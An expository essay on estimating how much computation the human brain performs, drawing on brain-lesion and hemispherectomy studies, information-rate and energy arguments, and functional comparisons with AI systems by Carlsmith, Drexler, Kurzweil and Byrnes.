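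Patients with brain damage show the same separation. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe aphasia who couldn't reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues studied 80 people with damage in various parts of the brain. The more of the multiple-demand network a patient had lost, the worse they did on tests of solving unfamiliar problems. Damage to the language network predicted trouble with listing words, but not scores on the problem-solving tests.

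A machine that reasons through text would need counterparts to both networks. By the figures above, they make up 12% to 21% of the cortex, which corresponds to 3e14 to 6e14 FLOP/s.

Understanding language may also require other areas. Colton Casto, Anna Ivanova, Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher argued in 2025 that the language network extracts only a fairly shallow meaning from a sentence, and that deeper understanding depends on passing that meaning to other areas, such as those that people use to picture a place or work out what someone else believes. Many of the areas for remembering, imagining and thinking about other people belong to the default mode network, which has 77 of the 360 areas in Ji and colleagues' list. Adding it to the list's language network and 50-area frontoparietal network, which contains the multiple-demand core, brings the total to 150 areas, or 42% of the cortex and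 1.1e15 FLOP/s. A task-specific count could therefore be from about a sixteenth to nearly half of the cortex-only count, depending on how much of ordinary understanding the task involves.

### Living with half a cortex

When a child has severe seizures that start in one half of the brain and that drugs can't control, surgeons may remove the cortex on that side, or disconnect it and leave it in place. Patients who have had this operation, called a hemispherectomy, are the best evidence on how well a person can think with far less cortex than usual.

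*The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) followed up patients who had surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital at an average age of seven. In nearly all cases the surgeons removed the cortex of one hemisphere but left the deep structures, and the operation doesn't touch the cerebellum. Of the 53 patients tested before and after surgery, 34 had an IQ change of less than 15 points, 11 lost 15 or more, and 8 gained 15 or more.

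| Cause of the seizures | Patients tested twice | Average IQ before | Average IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome, an inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia, a malformation that begins before birth | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Strokes or malformed blood vessels | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

The small changes don't show that half of a healthy cortex is unnecessary. Most of the children already had low scores, and the half surgeons removed was diseased and may have been disrupting the other half. Large falls were most common in the Rasmussen group, which started with the highest scores. Even that group averaged about 76 after surgery, higher than only about 5% of the general population.

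Some patients do much better. In 1975 Aaron Smith and Oscar Sugar described a man who had his left cortex removed when he was five. At 26 he had above-average language and intelligence scores and had finished university. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports on a more recent series of patients who had one hemisphere surgically disconnected. Six (26%) had severe cognitive impairment, which in most cases predated the operation. All the others went to ordinary schools or to schools adapted for their physical disabilities, and two completed university.

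In 2019 Dorit Kliemann, Lynn Paul and colleagues scanned six adults who had undergone hemispherectomy between the ages of three months and 11 years. All six could hold a normal conversation. Their remaining hemisphere had the same main networks as the brains of about 1,500 typical people, and activity within each network was organised in much the same way. The main difference was that the networks were more strongly connected to one another. A single hemisphere can evidently contain a complete set of networks, though the scans don't show how much each network can do.

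Half a cortex has about 8 billion neurons. If they fire at the usual rate, the cortex-only estimate falls from 2.6e15 to 1.3e15 FLOP/s. As with people born without a cerebellum, the brain's reorganisation doesn't weaken the case for a lower number. But the remaining cortex may be more active than usual, in which case the estimate would fall by less than half.

Half a cortex may not be enough for everything, because patients seem to lose some abilities more than others. *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026) summarises research showing that most patients stay stable or improve after surgery but develop more slowly than other children their age. Verbal intelligence tends to hold up better than visual and spatial intelligence, whichever side surgeons remove. A common explanation is "crowding", in which language takes over space in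 the remaining hemisphere that would otherwise serve visual and spatial skills. If so, half a cortex has room for ordinary language but not for the full range of human abilities at their usual level. Language also depends somewhat on which half remains. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis* cites a series of 40 patients in which language and verbal IQ were better when surgeons had operated on the side that was not dominant for language.

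The published successes are also not typical. Kliemann and colleagues chose people who functioned well enough to take part. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* began with 34 people with one disconnected hemisphere, but nine could not complete the scans. Such studies can show that ordinary thought is possible with half a cortex, as the university graduates do, but not how often it happens or whether the same people would have been more able with a whole cortex.

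### Ten bits per second

The figure of 10 bits per second comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist, for example, produces about 10 bits per second, because they hit about 10 keys a second and English text is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit.

Slow fingers might limit typing speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate seeing from moving. In one competition, people study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. Other tasks gave rates from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10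 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The rate counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of pressing a key slightly harder, which doesn't change the text and so adds no information.

Critics have objected both to the 10-bit figure and to what it leaves out. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure contested and gives other estimates, including about 35 bits per second for speech. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) found in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* that people could handle only 3 to 4 bits per second in one part of thinking, selecting and prioritising information.

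The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the case for conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in high data rates, calculates that describing a body's posture takes 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints, 10 possible positions for each and 10 readings a second.

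That calculation overstates the rate because it treats joints as independent and all positions as equally likely. When people walk, their joints move together, and each position is easy to predict from the one before. But a measure based on typing and games leaves out the many small corrections that affect whether someone crossing rough ground falls.

None of these figures limits the compute behind the behaviour, because an information rate measures how many alternatives a choice rules out, not how much work goes into choosing well. A chess player with 30 legal moves expresses at most about 5 bits by picking one, whether the player is a beginner who glances at the board or a program that examines millions of positions. Similarly, two language models that write the same text at two words per second produce the same number of bits. If each uses all its connection weights for every word, one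 with 100 billion weights needs about 5e11 FLOP/s and one with a trillion needs about 5e12.

Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained why thinking involves so many neurons, though they don't claim that it takes little compute. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has about a billion neurons. A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000, and a simulated circuit of 2,000 can reproduce many of the results from experiments on simple decisions. An image-recognition network with 650,000 units can sort photographs into 1,000 categories, which extracts about 10 bits from each picture.

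These comparisons make the puzzle look larger than it is, because each system does something much narrower than human reasoning. A circuit that chooses between two options doesn't have to represent what they mean or generate a third. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister suggests that the extra neurons may let people switch rapidly between tasks. A driver who looks from the road to a mirror to the speedometer needs different information each time, and making tea involves about 45 subtasks. The prefrontal cortex could contain thousands of modules that each handle one kind of subtask, though Zheng and Meister call this very speculative.

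If this account of the modules is right, most of the prefrontal cortex would be idle at any moment. A computer could keep the idle modules in memory and run only the one in use, so it would need much less compute than the number of neurons suggests, but not much less memory. The mechanistic formula already includes part of this reduction because it counts no compute for idle synapses, but it still counts the firing decisions of idle neurons.

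The low rate does limit how much people can learn. Someone who took in 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister compare this with a storage capacity of about 50 terabytes in the brain's synapses. But their limit assumes that people learn very little unconsciously, and their main evidence for this is that kittens raised among vertical stripes needed only about two bits to adjust.

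### The energy cost of hard thinking

The brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and concentrating hard adds little to that. In their review *The metabolic costs of cognition*, Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) estimate that goal-directed thinking raises the brain's glucose use by about 5%. The brain runs on about 17 watts, so this is an increase of less than one watt. Switching from rest to an easy task seems to account for most of the change in how brain networks use energy, and making the task harder adds only a little.

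In *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka put the increase even lower, reporting that solving problems usually raises overall energy use slightly or not at all. But *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* cites animal studies in which mental tasks used up glucose in particular brain regions. These findings are compatible, since a large local increase can make little difference to the total. Five per cent of the brain's 468 micromoles of glucose per minute is about 23 micromoles. If the language network and the multiple-demand core used all of that as extra glucose, their glucose use would rise by about 80%. The real increase is probably more spread out, and some of the default mode network's activity falls at the same time, which offsets part of the increase in the total.

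The 5% figure could mean that thinking uses only 5% of the brain's resources and the other 95% keeps the brain alive and ready. Someone who reads it this way might count only 5% of the cortex-only total, or 1.3e14 FLOP/s.

The other reading is that most of the background activity is part of thinking. People lying in a scanner with nothing to do still remember, plan and daydream, so the 5% is partly the difference between two kinds of thought. Upkeep can't account for the rest of the energy either. According to Jamadar and colleagues, about 70% of the energy grey matter uses goes to signalling between neurons, and only 30% to housekeeping and holding cells at their resting voltage. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) describes the neuroscientist Jordan Theriault's view that the brain is constantly predicting and planning. If he is right, a person working on a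 problem draws on models of the world that the "resting" brain has been maintaining.

A computer might not need all of this activity. Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that background signals keep neurons ready to respond, and that a much quieter brain would be slow to start a task. A chip can go from idle to full speed almost instantly, so it wouldn't need to use compute to stay ready. The brain also uses its resting activity to consolidate memories, but a system would need to imitate that only if it kept learning while in use.

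Data from patients with brain injuries can help test whether 5% is enough. In 2016 Johan Stender and colleagues measured glucose use in 131 people with severe injuries, many of them in a vegetative state. In patients who showed signs of awareness, the cortex of the less damaged hemisphere generally used glucose at 42% or more of the normal rate. Some of that energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling. If upkeep stayed at its normal level, signalling in a patient at the threshold would be about 17% of normal. If upkeep fell in proportion to total energy use, signalling would be 42% of normal. Applying these percentages to the cortex-only estimate gives 4.5e14 to 1.1e15 FLOP/s, several times the figure based on 5%. Reasoning probably takes more, because some patients just above the threshold can do little more than follow an object with their eyes or obey a simple command.

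## Estimates that assign a task a fraction of the brain

The task-specific counts above start with the compute of the whole cortex and keep only the share that a task uses. The functional method instead starts with the compute of an artificial system that performs the task and scales it up to the whole brain. This avoids modeling neurons, but the estimate depends heavily on how much of the brain one assumes the task occupies.

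### Dividing by a fraction

The calculation is:

whole-brain FLOP/s = FLOP/s of the artificial system ÷ fraction of the brain that does the same task

Suppose a program needs 1e10 FLOP/s to recognise images as fast as a person. If 1% of the brain does this job, the estimate for the whole brain is 1e12 FLOP/s. If 0.1% does, the estimate is 1e13. Counting fewer areas as doing the task therefore raises the estimate, whereas leaving out a region in the mechanistic formula lowers the total.

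The fraction also depends on whether it is measured by mass or by number of neurons. The visual cortex and its share of white matter make up about 11% to 22% of the brain's mass, depending on the map, but only 2% to 8% of its neurons. A whole-brain compute estimate based on the share of neurons is therefore about three to five times higher than one based on mass. The cerebellum's many tiny neurons cause most of this gap.

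### Sounds, speech and translation

In 2005 Kurzweil based an estimate of the brain's compute on software by the engineer Lloyd Watts that locates sounds, partly by comparing when they reach each ear. Watts estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 1e11 calculations per second. Kurzweil assumed that the auditory areas responsible have at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which gives at most 1e14 for the whole brain. But neurons in the brainstem make the first comparison between the two ears, so Kurzweil may have divided by the wrong region's share of neurons.

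Eric Drexler made several estimates of this kind in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. For each one, he combined the published compute requirement of a neural network with a rough guess at the fraction of its ongoing activity that the brain would use for an equivalent task.

| Task | Artificial system | FLOP/s | Fraction of brain | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
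|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil) | Watts's software | 1e11 | 0.1% | 1e14 |
| Transcribing speech (Drexler) | Baidu's Deep Speech 2 | 1e9 | 0.1% | 1e12 |
| Classifying ten images a second (Drexler) | Google's Inception | 1e10 | 0.1% | 1e13 |
| Translating a sentence a second (Drexler) | Google's translation network | 1e11 | 1% | 1e13 |

Kurzweil assigned 0.1% of the brain to locating sounds and Drexler assigned 0.1% to recognizing speech, yet their estimates for the whole brain differ by a factor of 100. Locating a voice is unlikely to be 100 times harder than transcribing it, so at least one of the compute figures or brain fractions is probably far off.

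Drexler argued that the fractions don't need to be precise. If the brain needed more than 1e15 FLOP/s, transcribing speech would have to take less than a millionth of the brain, or fewer than about 86,000 neurons, and translation less than a ten-thousandth. He found such small fractions implausible and concluded that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. His result is near the bottom of the 1e12 to 1e28 range of estimates that AI Impacts collected.

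The argument works only if the network does most of what that fraction of the brain does. A person listening to speech also follows its meaning, recognises the speaker and notices their mood. If transcription were a thousandth of the work that the 0.1% does, the right fraction would be a millionth. Drexler acknowledged that the speech system he used handles little meaning and that the translation system doesn't represent broader understanding.

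### Scaling up from the cerebellum

Kurzweil's other 2005 estimate, 1e15, also comes from dividing by a fraction. He started with a simulation of 10,000 cerebellar neurons and in effect treated those neurons as a ten-millionth of the brain.

Applying Kurzweil's rate of 10,000 calculations per second per neuron only to the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons gives 6.9e14 calculations per second and leaves the rest of the brain without an estimate. At the same rate, the other 17 billion neurons would add only 1.7e14. But if a cortical neuron needs 12 times as much compute as a granule cell, in line with the energy figures for the two cell types, the cortex alone would need about 2e15, more than Kurzweil's total for the whole brain. The simulation therefore doesn't establish how much compute the cortex alone would need.

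Kurzweil took the similarity of these figures to Moravec's retina-based estimate of 1e14 as support for the method. But Kurzweil scaled by neuron count, and doing the same for Moravec's estimate would have reduced it to between 1e12 and 1e13.

### Recognising images

Carlsmith applied the method to EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It uses 1e9 FLOPs per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so the starting estimate is 1e10 FLOP/s.

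Carlsmith raised this compute estimate to allow for ways in which people see better than the network. A factor of 10 allows for the eye's finer resolution, since about a million nerve fibres carry its signals, while the network takes about 150,000 input values. A factor of 100 is roughly the extra compute used by a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs, and his highest factor, 1,000, is a guess.

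To estimate the fraction, he assumed that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons and devotes 0.3% to 10% of its capacity to this kind of task. The 0.3% figure corresponds to 1% of V1.

| Case | Share of visual cortex | Share of brain | Network's FLOP/s | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 1e11 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1e12 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
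| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1e13 | 3e16 to 3e17 |

The highest result is 30,000 times the lowest. Differences in the share of the brain assigned to the task account for a factor of about 330, and differences in the network's compute account for the remaining factor of 100.

Better anatomical data narrow the range only a little. With 2 to 7 billion neurons in the visual cortex, the middle case gives 1.2e15 to 4.3e15. Measuring the visual cortex by mass instead gives about 5e14 to 9e14. Both estimates still assume that image recognition takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, and there is much less evidence for that assumption than for the anatomy.

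The monkey V1 recordings described earlier offer one way to check that share. The picture on the screen explained roughly 14% of the variation in firing across all the neurons, and networks trained to recognise objects could predict about half of that, or about 7% of the total. However, predicting a neuron's activity is different from performing its function. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that a trivial fact about a computer can explain half the variation in its transistors' activity without showing what they compute.

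The estimates also depend on the task. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and labels every object in a picture, needs 3e11 FLOPs per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Dividing that number by the same fraction would make each estimate 300 times larger. But finding every object presumably uses more of the visual cortex than naming the main one, so the fraction should also be larger, by an unknown amount.

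Estimates based on the retina don't require drawing a region's borders, since the retina is a separate piece of tissue, but they still vary greatly. Moravec's estimate of 1e9 calculations per second covers only edge and motion detection, while more recent networks that predict the spikes of the retina's output cells imply 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole retina. Scaling the network-based estimates up to the whole brain gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers this weak evidence for a high number, because the networks may be much larger than the task requires.

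He also gives little weight to the image estimates, though he thinks they make it somewhat less likely that his mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 is far too low. For the image estimates to come out well above 1e17, matching just 1% of V1 would have to take about 1,000 times more compute than EfficientNet-B2 uses.

### Language models and language areas

Byrnes made a similar comparison in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He guessed that two runs of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, take about a tenth as many FLOPs as the brain's language areas use in 0.3 seconds. He thought the two did comparable amounts of useful thinking, so he doubted that the brain gets more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does.

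Jacob Cannell objected in the comments that GPT-3 should be compared with the language areas, not the whole brain. Byrnes replied that he had already allowed for this by treating those areas as about a tenth of the cortex. Their numbers were fairly close. Cannell estimated that two runs of GPT-3 take about 8e11 FLOPs, compared with 3e11 to 3e12 for 0.3 seconds of the language areas, depending on whether the whole brain runs at 1e13 or 1e14 FLOP/s.

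Cannell's figure for GPT-3 works out to about 2.7e12 FLOP/s. The table shows how much compute this implies for the cortex if GPT-3 performs the functions of different parts of it.

| Part of the cortex that GPT-3 matches | Share of cortex | FLOP/s for the whole cortex |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | 2.7e12 |
| Language, frontoparietal and default mode networks | 42% | 6.3e12 |
| Byrnes's language areas | 10% | 2.7e13 |
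| Language network only | 6% | 4.4e13 |

No single row fits GPT-3 well. People write grammatical text mainly with the language network, but GPT-3 could also recall facts, do simple arithmetic and write some code, which people do largely with other networks. Including those networks lowers the estimate. But GPT-3 did many of these things much worse than people do, so counting each network in full would make the estimate too low.

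Cannell argued that experiments had settled that language models and the brain's language areas compute mostly the same thing. The best-known support comes from a 2020 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, which *AI + the human brain* quotes. They tested how well the internal activity of various models predicted the brain activity of people reading or listening to the same text. The best model, GPT-2 XL, predicted nearly all the brain activity that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. The predictions were better in the language network than elsewhere in the brain, which supports comparing language models with that network.

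A 2024 reanalysis of the data by Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues weakened this evidence. It found that much of the models' success came from simple features. In the brain-scan data, a sentence's length, its position in the passage and the meanings of individual words explained most of what the trained models could predict. The models' representation of context, which matters most for understanding language, added only a little.

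Byrnes objected more generally that similar activity is poor evidence that two systems use the same method. Suppose the visual cortex were a convolutional network, but scientists knew only about an older design in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They would probably find similar features in similar layers of the brain and the older network, and might wrongly conclude that the two worked the same way. Similar activity is therefore also poor evidence that two systems need the same compute.

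The brain recordings can't show which model's compute to use, either. Using GPT-2 XL, the model that best matched the brain, instead of GPT-3 would cut every figure in the table by a factor of more than 100, because GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion connection weights and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

Cannell also pointed out that GPT-3 learned from almost 1,000 times as much language as a person does. He estimated that training it took 3e23 FLOPs, compared with 1e21 to 1e22 for the language areas over a person's lifetime. He argued that the brain uses a larger network to learn from less data. Byrnes thought this argument was coherent but mostly wrong. If Cannell is right, a system that also had to learn language from as little data as a person does would probably need more compute to run than GPT-3, and the estimates in the table would be too low.

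### Whether the fraction has a definite value

All these estimates assume that a task uses some fraction of the brain, even if nobody has measured that fraction. But most brain areas do more than one job. If an area does ten jobs at once and the artificial system does only one, dividing the system's compute by the whole area's share of the brain makes the estimate about ten times too low.

Dividing by the share of an area's activity that serves the task would be better, but that share may not exist. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. Both help to move loads, but a horse's legs also climb, jump and kick, and no part of a leg does only what a wheelbarrow does. It isn't clear that even "at least a millionth" is a sensible answer. If image recognition relates to the visual cortex in the same way, even a very cautious fraction doesn't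 make the estimate safe.

The fraction could mean how much smaller the region could be if evolution redesigned it to do everything except that task. It could also mean the share of spikes or signalling energy that the task causes. The first is almost impossible to estimate, and the second would still count activity that serves several purposes at once.

The artificial system also has to match the human skill, which is hard to define. The networks in Carlsmith's estimate chose among 1,000 categories, while people can probably recognise more than 10,000, including particular things such as their own mug. The performance of image networks from that period fell by 40% to 45% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to be less predictable. In another test, networks beat people by more than five percentage points on pictures shown for a fifth of a second, as long as the pictures resembled the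 networks' training data.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post raised the same problem for language. Byrnes thought that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores information that a 2022 language model also contains. The commenter replied that this assumes such models already have everything human-level language requires, and that working out how much it requires is the hardest part of the question.

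Newer systems match people on many more tasks, but the compute needed for a given skill keeps changing. In 2024, a version of Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights correctly answered about two thirds of the questions on a standard test of academic knowledge, compared with 44% for GPT-3. Replacing GPT-3 with the Llama model would lower each figure in the table by a factor of about 20, even though the brain has not changed.

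The method can also give absurdly low results for tasks that the brain does badly. Multiplying two long numbers takes a computer one FLOP. If a person needs 100 seconds and 1% of the brain to do the same multiplication, the formula gives one FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith considers object recognition a fairer test, because evolution had a long time to make the brain good at spotting food and predators. Translation is a much newer skill, so the brain may do it less efficiently. If so, Drexler's figure of 1e13 for translation is probably too low.

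## How the meaning of "human-level" changes the count

Which brain regions belong in a compute estimate depends on which human abilities the machine has to match. A machine that matches people at drafting contracts would probably need counterparts to different regions than one that matches people at repairing roofs. Carlsmith chose the widest target, every task that a human brain can perform, and concluded that it requires most of the brain. Narrower targets reduce the compute needed, but usually by less than a factor of two.

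### Carlsmith's argument for the whole brain

Carlsmith grants that some tasks don't need the whole brain, since people with missing parts can still do many things. But his estimate has to cover the tasks that people do worst without those parts, and he thinks some of them, perhaps neurosurgery or calligraphy, depend crucially on the cerebellum. He also finds it unlikely that evolution would have kept large parts of the brain that use a lot of energy but are strictly unnecessary. He doubts that leaving regions out would lower the estimate by a factor of ten.

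The concession has good support, and it covers at least some desk work, because the accountant described earlier did her job without a cerebellum. But WashU Medicine's *Mind’s quality control center found in long-ignored brain area* puts the share of the cerebellum devoted to movement at only 20%, so its role in movement doesn't justify leaving all of it out of a desk-work estimate. If a desk-work system needed the other 80%, leaving out the movement share would lower the estimate by only about 2.4e14 FLOP/s, or 6% of the whole-brain total worked out below. The case for leaving out the entire cerebellum rests on the patients described earlier, and it is stronger for competent desk work than for the work of a leading expert.

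The neurosurgery example is convincing for people. Constantin's *What does the Cerebellum Do Anyway?* describes how patients with cerebellar disease overshoot or undershoot when they reach for something, break one smooth movement into several, and develop a tremor as they start to move. Nobody could operate on a brain with these symptoms, and a robot surgeon would need something that does the cerebellum's job. But the example matters only if "human-level" includes manual skill. Someone asking when AI could take over computer-based scientific research has no reason to include manual skills such as calligraphy.

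The cerebellum uses about 13% of the brain's energy, or roughly 2 watts, and natural selection would probably have shrunk it if it did nothing useful. This doesn't show that the cerebellum is needed for thinking, since helping people walk and throw could justify that energy use. Carlsmith also lists constraints on evolution that matter less to engineers, including slow and unreliable cells, a limited energy supply and a genome of limited size. A machine may not need a region that exists mainly to get around these constraints.

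He is right to doubt a saving of a factor of ten. The saving is largest when firing decisions account for most of the compute and every neuron needs the same amount, because the total is then proportional to the number of neurons. Leaving out the cerebellum and the sensory and motor areas that make up 22% of the cortex reduces the count from 86 billion neurons to about 12.8 billion, a factor of 6.7. Adding the compute for synapses reduces that factor at the firing rates assumed here. Only a count limited to a few cortical networks saves more. For example, the language network and the core of the multiple-demand network together need about 3.1e14 FLOP/s, a twelfth of the whole-brain total, but this count leaves out much of what people use to understand what they read.

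### Tasks that may use most of the brain efficiently

Paul Christiano thought that the brain does some tasks with close to maximal efficiency while using much of its resources. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he reasoned that people can do an enormous variety of tasks on an enormous variety of inputs, so there is probably at least one such case.

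Christiano compared this to a computer from the 1960s. It was primitive, but many of its programs, such as those for sorting lists, were probably close to optimal. He also pointed to the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The crudest method tries every combination, which takes 2^n steps for n variables, or about a billion for 30. Cleverer methods are much faster on many formulas, but most computer scientists think no method does much better on all of them. A crude method can therefore be nearly optimal for some inputs, and the brain handles so many tasks and inputs that a few such cases would be enough.

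This is a reason to doubt that some clever program could do everything a brain does with a millionth of the compute. It doesn't settle which regions to count, because by "close to" optimal Christiano meant within a factor of 10 or 100, which is more than the saving from leaving out the cerebellum and the sensory and motor areas together. The task that the brain does efficiently might also be one that nobody would want a machine to do. The argument gets weaker as the target gets narrower, because a shorter list of tasks is less likely to include one that the brain does efficiently.

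### Three targets

Three targets cover most of what people mean by human-level AI:

- Desk work: the system takes in text and produces text, as in programming, mathematics, writing and planning.
- Desk work with perception: it can also see and hear, so it can read an X-ray or follow a meeting.
- Physical work: it can also control a body well enough to cook, build or operate on a patient.

If "human-level" means able to do desk work, the count includes the deep structures and all of the cortex except the sensory and motor areas, which make up 22% of it. Including perception adds the areas for vision and hearing, about 16% of the cortex. Including physical work adds the areas for touch and movement and the cerebellum, so the count then covers the whole brain.

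The next table gives the compute for each target, assuming 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron and average firing rates of 0.16 times per second for cortical neurons and once per second for granule cells. The last column gives each granule cell a twelfth of the usual compute for firing decisions, in line with its energy use.

| Target | 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse | 1 FLOP per spike | 1 FLOP per spike, cheaper granule cells |
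|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 2.1e15 | 1.5e14 | 1.5e14 |
| Desk work with perception | 2.5e15 | 1.9e14 | 1.9e14 |
| Physical work | 3.9e15 | 8.9e14 | 2.6e14 |
| Physical work ÷ desk work | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 |

In the first column, the deep structures account for 1.4e14 of the desk-work figure. Vision and hearing add 4.2e14, touch and movement add 1.5e14, and the cerebellum adds 1.2e15. Perception therefore adds fairly little, about a fifth more compute, and most of the compute that physical work adds comes from the cerebellum.

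The factor of 6 in the middle column is the least likely of the three, because it assumes that a firing decision takes as much compute in a granule cell as in a cortical neuron. The estimate for physical work could also be too low. If there are 1.5e13 synapses on the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, as in the higher human estimates, the first column's 3.9e15 rises to 4.9e15, or 2.3 times the figure for desk work. The estimate could instead be too high, since a small trained network might be able to replace most of the cerebellum.

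### Reusing compute, but not memory

These totals assume that every region runs all the time, as it does in a brain. A computer can use the same chip to plan a journey and then to recognise a face. If it does one task at a time, it needs only enough FLOP/s for the most demanding one, but its memory has to hold what it knows about all of them:

FLOP/s needed = the largest FLOP/s that any one task takes

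memory needed = everything that any of the tasks uses, with shared parts counted once

Suppose that writing a proof takes 1.1e15 FLOP/s in the language, frontoparietal and default mode networks, and that calligraphy takes 1.7e15 FLOP/s in the cerebellum and the regions for vision, touch and movement. A machine would need 2.8e15 FLOP/s to do both at once, but only 1.7e15 to do them in turn.

Of Carlsmith's two examples, calligraphy may need the cerebellum but little abstract reasoning, so adding it to the list of tasks increases the memory needed but not necessarily the FLOP/s. Neurosurgery is better evidence for a whole-brain count, because a surgeon has to see, feel, move, remember anatomy and change plans within the same few seconds. Carlsmith expects some tasks to require most of the brain, and one such task would be enough to justify a whole-brain figure.

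Memory may be a tighter limit than FLOP/s. Carlsmith's FLOP/s estimates leave it out, but he makes a rough comparison of the brain's storage with the V100 chip's. If each of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses stores about one byte, matching the brain's storage would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Even 3,000 of them could perform 3e17 FLOP/s, which is far more than the brain estimate calls for and more than 100 times the cortex-only estimate.

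Keeping the data outside the chips doesn't solve the problem, because the chips couldn't read it fast enough. Twenty-six V100s could supply the cortex-only estimate of 2.6e15 FLOP/s. At 0.16 spikes per second, the machine would have to read about 2.4e13 bytes per second for the cortex's 1.5e14 synapses. Christiano puts a V100's external bandwidth at 3e11 bytes per second, so 26 of them could take in only 7.8e12, about a third of what they need.

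If memory determines how much hardware is needed, leaving out regions saves even less. Memory depends on the number of synapses, so the cerebellum's huge number of neurons hardly matters. The whole brain has about 1.3 to 1.4 times as many synapses as the regions kept for desk work. Both the whole brain and those regions would need less memory if the brain stores far less than a byte per synapse. If everything a person has learned fits in 100 gigabytes, the top of the range described earlier, three or four V100s could hold it.

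### Performing a skill and learning it

A brain region may help a person learn a skill even if they can later perform it without that region. Henry Molaison could talk about his childhood after losing much of his hippocampus, but he couldn't form new memories of events. Injury to the cerebellum seems to cause lasting harm to thinking when it happens early in life but not when it happens in adulthood.

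Whether the estimate needs to include the parts of the brain used for learning depends on what the machine has to do after training. Carlsmith notes that many tasks, such as tying shoelaces, involve little learning once a person knows how. But learning something new is also a task the brain can perform, so an estimate that covers every task has to include it. A desk-work system that a company trains once and then copies could drop any part that only helped with training, unless it has to learn a new job in its first month, as a human employee does.

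Training also takes far more compute than running. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 1e10 FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 1e19 to train, a billion times more. Leaving a region out of training saves compute only if the system doesn't take much longer to learn without it. Leaving out the cerebellum lowers the 3.9e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain to 2.7e15, so the saving disappears if learning takes about 1.4 times as long. The woman in China who was born without a cerebellum didn't speak intelligibly until she was six, well after most children. One case can't show how much longer learning would take in general, and slurring may explain part of her delay, but it is a reason to be more cautious about leaving the cerebellum out of training than out of running.

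### What AI systems can already do

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites two signs of how far AI has come in mathematics. One is AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalisation of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean 4, a computer-checkable proof language. The same year's models still made mistakes on simple pictures. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models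 more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

The 73% partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues built the test. They preferred questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong, and the share of errors also depends on how many questions involve pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids the first problem by choosing its 2,876 visual questions because people find them easy, regardless of how well models do on them. Models showed consistent weaknesses on these questions too.

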